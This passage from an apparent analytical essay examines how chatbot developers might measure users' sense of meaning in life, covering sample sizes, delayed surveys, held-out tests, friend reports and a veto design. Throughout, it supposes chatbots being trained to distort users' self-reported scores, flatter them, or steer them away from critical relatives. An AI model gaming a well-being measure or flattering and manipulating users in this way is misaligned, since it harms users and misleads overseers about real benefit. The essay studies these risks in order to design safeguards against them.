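where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting 0.02 takes about 39,200. If only 28 percent of people replied, as in Anthropic's second survey, the company would have to invite 140,000 per group to get 39,200 answers.

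Adjusting for earlier scores would cut the required sample roughly in half, since presence scores a month apart correlated at 0.70 in the original validation of the MLQ. The signal from any one person would still be very weak. If one version of a chatbot raises scores by 0.02 standard deviations more than another, and a developer compares one user of each, the user of the better version will have the higher score only 50.6 percent of the time.

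Small samples also favour distortion, because distorting people's answers can change scores more than helping them does. Suppose one version of a chatbot raises the meaning people feel by 0.02 standard deviations, while another changes only their answers, by 0.15, as much as the authoritarianism scale did. A company that tested each version on 1,000 people would usually detect the second effect and miss the first, and would then release the version that hadn't helped its users.

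A related difficulty, described in *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024), is that well-being changes slowly while developers optimize AI quickly. The largest companies have enough users to detect even tiny effects, but this also lets them optimize harder. If the questionnaire rewards distortion, they will find that distortion more reliably.

### Asking later and asking more

In the model, a score is the sum of the meaning a person feels (T) and whatever else affects their answers (B). If T takes nine times as much effort to raise as B, 10 percent of any gain in the score comes from T.

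Delaying the questionnaire makes temporary changes in B harder to exploit. Suppose users answer a month after a conversation, when half of any lift in mood has worn off but real gains in meaning remain. The chatbot then has to raise B by two points on the day to raise it by one point at follow-up. Effort grows with the square of the change, so this takes four times the effort, and the real share of the gain rises from 10 percent to 4 / (9 + 4), or 31 percent. Delay does not help against changes in B that last, such as lower standards or a well-rehearsed life story, and training would shift towards those. Delay also gives dissatisfied users more time to leave, so the company would have to follow up everyone who started with each version, including those who had stopped using it.

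Using several measures guards against faults peculiar to one of them, but not against faults they share. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, the blogger amandango proposes a public ranking of AI systems based on three user ratings of each interaction: how it made them feel, whether it helped them make their own choices, and how far they achieved what they wanted. A friendly chat could raise all three ratings at once, so a developer who optimized their average would still have reason to make the chatbot friendlier.

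Records of behaviour are harder for a good mood to distort, but they can be difficult to interpret. *Optimising for Flourishing* notes that greater use of support services may mean that people are worse off or that they can get help more easily. A company that treated greater use as a bad sign might discourage its users from seeking help.

### Evidence from outside training

A held-out measure reveals changes in B only if those changes don't affect the held-out measure too. It also becomes less useful each time a company consults it. If a version with no real benefit has a 5 percent chance of passing the held-out test by luck, a company that tests 20 such versions has a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. An independent body could run the test and limit how often each company may use it.

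Reports from friends can reveal changes that exist only in the user's own answers, but they need larger samples. If friends' ratings rise only 0.4 times as much as felt meaning, a real gain of 0.1 standard deviations shows up as 0.04, and a trial would need about 9,800 people per group to detect it. The chatbot might also affect whom users choose to rate them. A user who has stopped speaking to a critical brother on the chatbot's advice is unlikely to name him, so researchers should collect the names before the first conversation.

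*Optimising for Flourishing* also calls for randomized trials in which one group gives up AI. Comparing two chatbots cannot show whether people would be better off with neither. A trial with an abstaining group can reveal what AI use displaces, as the two-week break from AI assistants did, but it cannot separate T from B. If a chatbot has taught people to describe their lives as purposeful, they will score higher than the abstainers even if their lives feel no different.

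Abstaining from AI is also becoming difficult. Laukkonen and colleagues report that Google's AI search summaries have more than two billion users a month, so someone who gives up chatbots may still read AI-written answers every day. A trial would then underestimate the total effect of AI, although it could still measure the effect of chatbots.

### Limiting the reward for a high score

Minimum thresholds prevent a company from offsetting a loss of meaning with higher incomes, or harm to one group with benefits to another. But checking small groups requires a lot of data. A trial that recruited at random would need about 31,400 users of each version to detect a loss of 0.1 standard deviations among people who make up 5 percent of users. Distortion can also hide a loss. If T falls by 0.3 points while B rises by 0.3, the score does not change and the chatbot stays above the threshold.

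Companies could also limit how hard they optimize by testing only a few versions or stopping training early. This helps most if the early gains are real, but the company would need another measure to know when to stop.

A stricter limit is to use the scale only as a veto. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a chatbot. If it releases the one with the highest meaning score, that version will on average score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean of the 20. If it instead rejects the two lowest-scoring versions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, its release will average about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean. The veto puts roughly a tenth as much selection pressure on the scale, so any distortion the veto introduces should be much smaller.

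This advantage disappears if the company builds the veto into training, for example by penalizing the chatbot whenever users' scores fall. Training would then favour the easiest way to keep scores up, which may be to raise B. The veto works better as a final check by people who gain nothing from the release.

A veto based on meaning scores also means the developer still needs another training target. If that target is users' approval, training will keep favouring flattery, and the veto will stop it only if meaning scores visibly fall, which they might not. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery made people less satisfied with their social lives without measurably affecting their emotional well-being. If meaning scores had also stayed the same, the veto would not have blocked the flattering chatbot.
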